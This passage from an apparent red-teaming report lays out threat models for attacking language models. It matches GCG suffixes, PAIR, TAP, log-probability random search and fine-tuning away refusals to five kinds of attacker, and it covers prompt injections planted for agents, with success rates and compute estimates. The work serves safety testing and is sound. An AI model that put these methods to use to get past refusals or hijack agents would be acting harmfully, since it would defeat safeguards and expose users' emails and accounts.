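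A threat model for suffixes also has to distinguish knowing the weights from controlling the copy of the model that answers. GCG requires the weights but doesn't change them, so it suits an attacker who can study a model's weights but has to attack a copy that someone else runs.

### Five attackers

The table applies these distinctions to five attackers.

| Attacker | Can compute gradients through the model | Can change the copy that answers | Attack that fits |
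|---|---|---|---|
| User of a closed chat service | No | No | Readable prompts, written by hand or by PAIR or TAP |
| Someone planting text for an agent built on open weights | Yes | No | TAP and GCG-style injections |
| Someone running their own copy of the weights | Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning |
| Customer with log-probabilities or fine-tuning | No | Only with fine-tuning | Random search, or fine-tuning |
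| Authorised tester inside the laboratory | Yes | Yes | All of these |

A user of a closed chat service can try pretexts, use PAIR or TAP, or copy a prompt that worked on another model. They could also paste in a suffix optimized on an open model, but ordinary GCG suffixes rarely work on recent closed models, and a readable prompt has a better chance.

Some chat users can make far more attempts than others. A person with one account may stop after a few refusals or lose the account. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts in a campaign to copy Claude's reasoning, and sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. At that rate, running PAIR's full 90 queries on each of 100 requests would take less than five minutes. The operator of the biology platform returned within days of being banned. A test that stops at 90 queries may be realistic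 for a person with one account but not for operators like these.

GCG makes the most sense for an attacker who plants text for an agent built on open weights. The attacker can download the model and run the search on their own machine, but they can't remove the refusals from the copy they want to fool, because it runs on someone else's computer. Even here, GCG isn't clearly the best choice, since TAP did better overall on Qwen3-4B. Universal GCG did at least as well on office tasks, though, so a developer should test with both.

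Token position also matters for planted text. Hofer and colleagues used GCG to optimize 30 tokens around the attacker's instruction in the office tasks. The injections succeeded about 14% of the time with half the tokens on each side, 8% with all of them before the instruction, and 3% with all of them after it. Testing only suffixes would have missed most of the successes.

Planted text can work without optimisation. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, stating the attacker's instruction plainly worked about 25% of the time on team-messaging tasks, about 20% on banking tasks, and hardly ever on office and travel tasks. The threat model should therefore list the agent's tools and tasks as well as the attacker's access.

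A threat model should also specify what the attacker knows about the user. Universal injections that TAP found for GPT-5 worked on new combinations of tasks from the kinds of work used in the search, but never on travel tasks, which the search had left out. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the injections lost little of their effect on travel tasks. At least with these injections, an attacker who doesn't know what the agent will be doing is a much smaller threat to GPT-5 than to Qwen3-4B.

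Someone who runs their own copy of the weights has no need for a suffix. They can fine-tune the refusals away, as Panfilov and colleagues did with 22 open models. Suppose they train a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,500 examples of 500 tokens each, and go through the examples three times. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, so the total is

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 1,500 × 500 × 3 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs

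Fine-tuning takes about an eighth of the 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs that a full GCG search takes for a single request, and the fine-tuned model will answer many requests. The figure depends on the length of the examples, but fine-tuning would still use less computation than the search if they were several times longer.

GCG's success rate is therefore a poor measure of what this attacker can achieve. A developer who plans to release a model's weights learns more by removing the refusals and measuring what the model can do without them. Refusals still matter for people who download a model and use it without modifying it, so the developer may also want to run PAIR or GCG on the original model.

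A customer who can see log-probabilities can run random search. One who can fine-tune the model can try to train the refusals away or, if the settings allow it, use the reported training loss to guide a search. The provider can inspect the training examples and monitor the queries, so it has more chances to stop these customers than to stop someone who has the weights.

A provider that offers log-probabilities or fine-tuning only to trusted customers should still test against attacks that use them, because someone who steals a customer's key may gain the same access if the key allows it. Anthropic describes criminals who collected access keys from apps and public code, then ran their own work on the owners' accounts. One hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

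The authorised tester can imitate the other four attackers and combine their methods. The tester can compute gradients, read every probability, retrain the model and turn each filter on or off. If PAIR breaks a model more often than GCG does, the tester should tune GCG or use a stronger method before reporting the result.

### What a passed test is worth

Resistance to suffixes optimized on an open model is weak evidence that a closed model is robust. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, withstood ordinary GCG suffixes from Vicuna but not random search guided by its own log-probabilities. A transferred suffix can fail because the target model can't interpret it, which doesn't imply that the model would refuse a better attack.

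Transfer tests are worth running because outsiders can carry out this attack, whereas they can't run GCG on the closed model itself. The tests also take little time once somebody has made the suffixes, and a failure would be important news. But a pass isn't very informative, especially if the developer used only a few suffixes from one small model.

The test may also become harder to pass. Anthropic says that several Chinese companies have trained their models on huge numbers of Claude's answers, and that Alibaba did this for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. These models could be better surrogates for Claude than Qwen3-4B, which Hofer and colleagues used, though experiments on open models have given conflicting results about how much such training helps an attacker. Anthropic could settle the question by optimising suffixes on those with public weights and testing the suffixes on Claude.

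A white-box test by the developer covers more than outsiders can reach, because the developer can run every attack that they can and many others. This supports a claim about the best possible attacks:

outsider's best possible success rate ≤ developer's best possible success rate

But a test measures only the attacks that the developer ran, so an outsider can still do better than the test result. A developer who ran only GCG on Qwen3-4B, for example, would have missed much of what TAP could do. Outsiders also have more people and time than any testing team.

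The opposite complaint is that white-box tests exaggerate the danger. A developer might find a suffix that no outsider could discover, then block it in a way that makes the model refuse more harmless requests. To avoid this, the developer can report white-box and query-only results separately and prioritize weaknesses that both kinds of attack expose. The white-box result still shows how much of the model's safety depends on keeping its weights secret.

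The weights can stop being secret if someone steals them or the company decides to release the model. Anyone who has them can then fine-tune the refusals away and run the model without the original service's filters. A company that expects to release a model should therefore test it without filters first, since it can't take the weights back.

A thief who steals a model's weights to get harmful answers will retrain the stolen copy, however well the original resists GCG. Resistance to suffixes therefore matters after a theft only if other people keep using the same model. The thief could then search for prompt injections on the stolen copy and plant them where customers' agents will read them, to reach emails or bank accounts that the copy has no access to. A company that runs such agents has a reason to test them with GCG even while its weights are secret, and to replace the model quickly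 if the weights leak.
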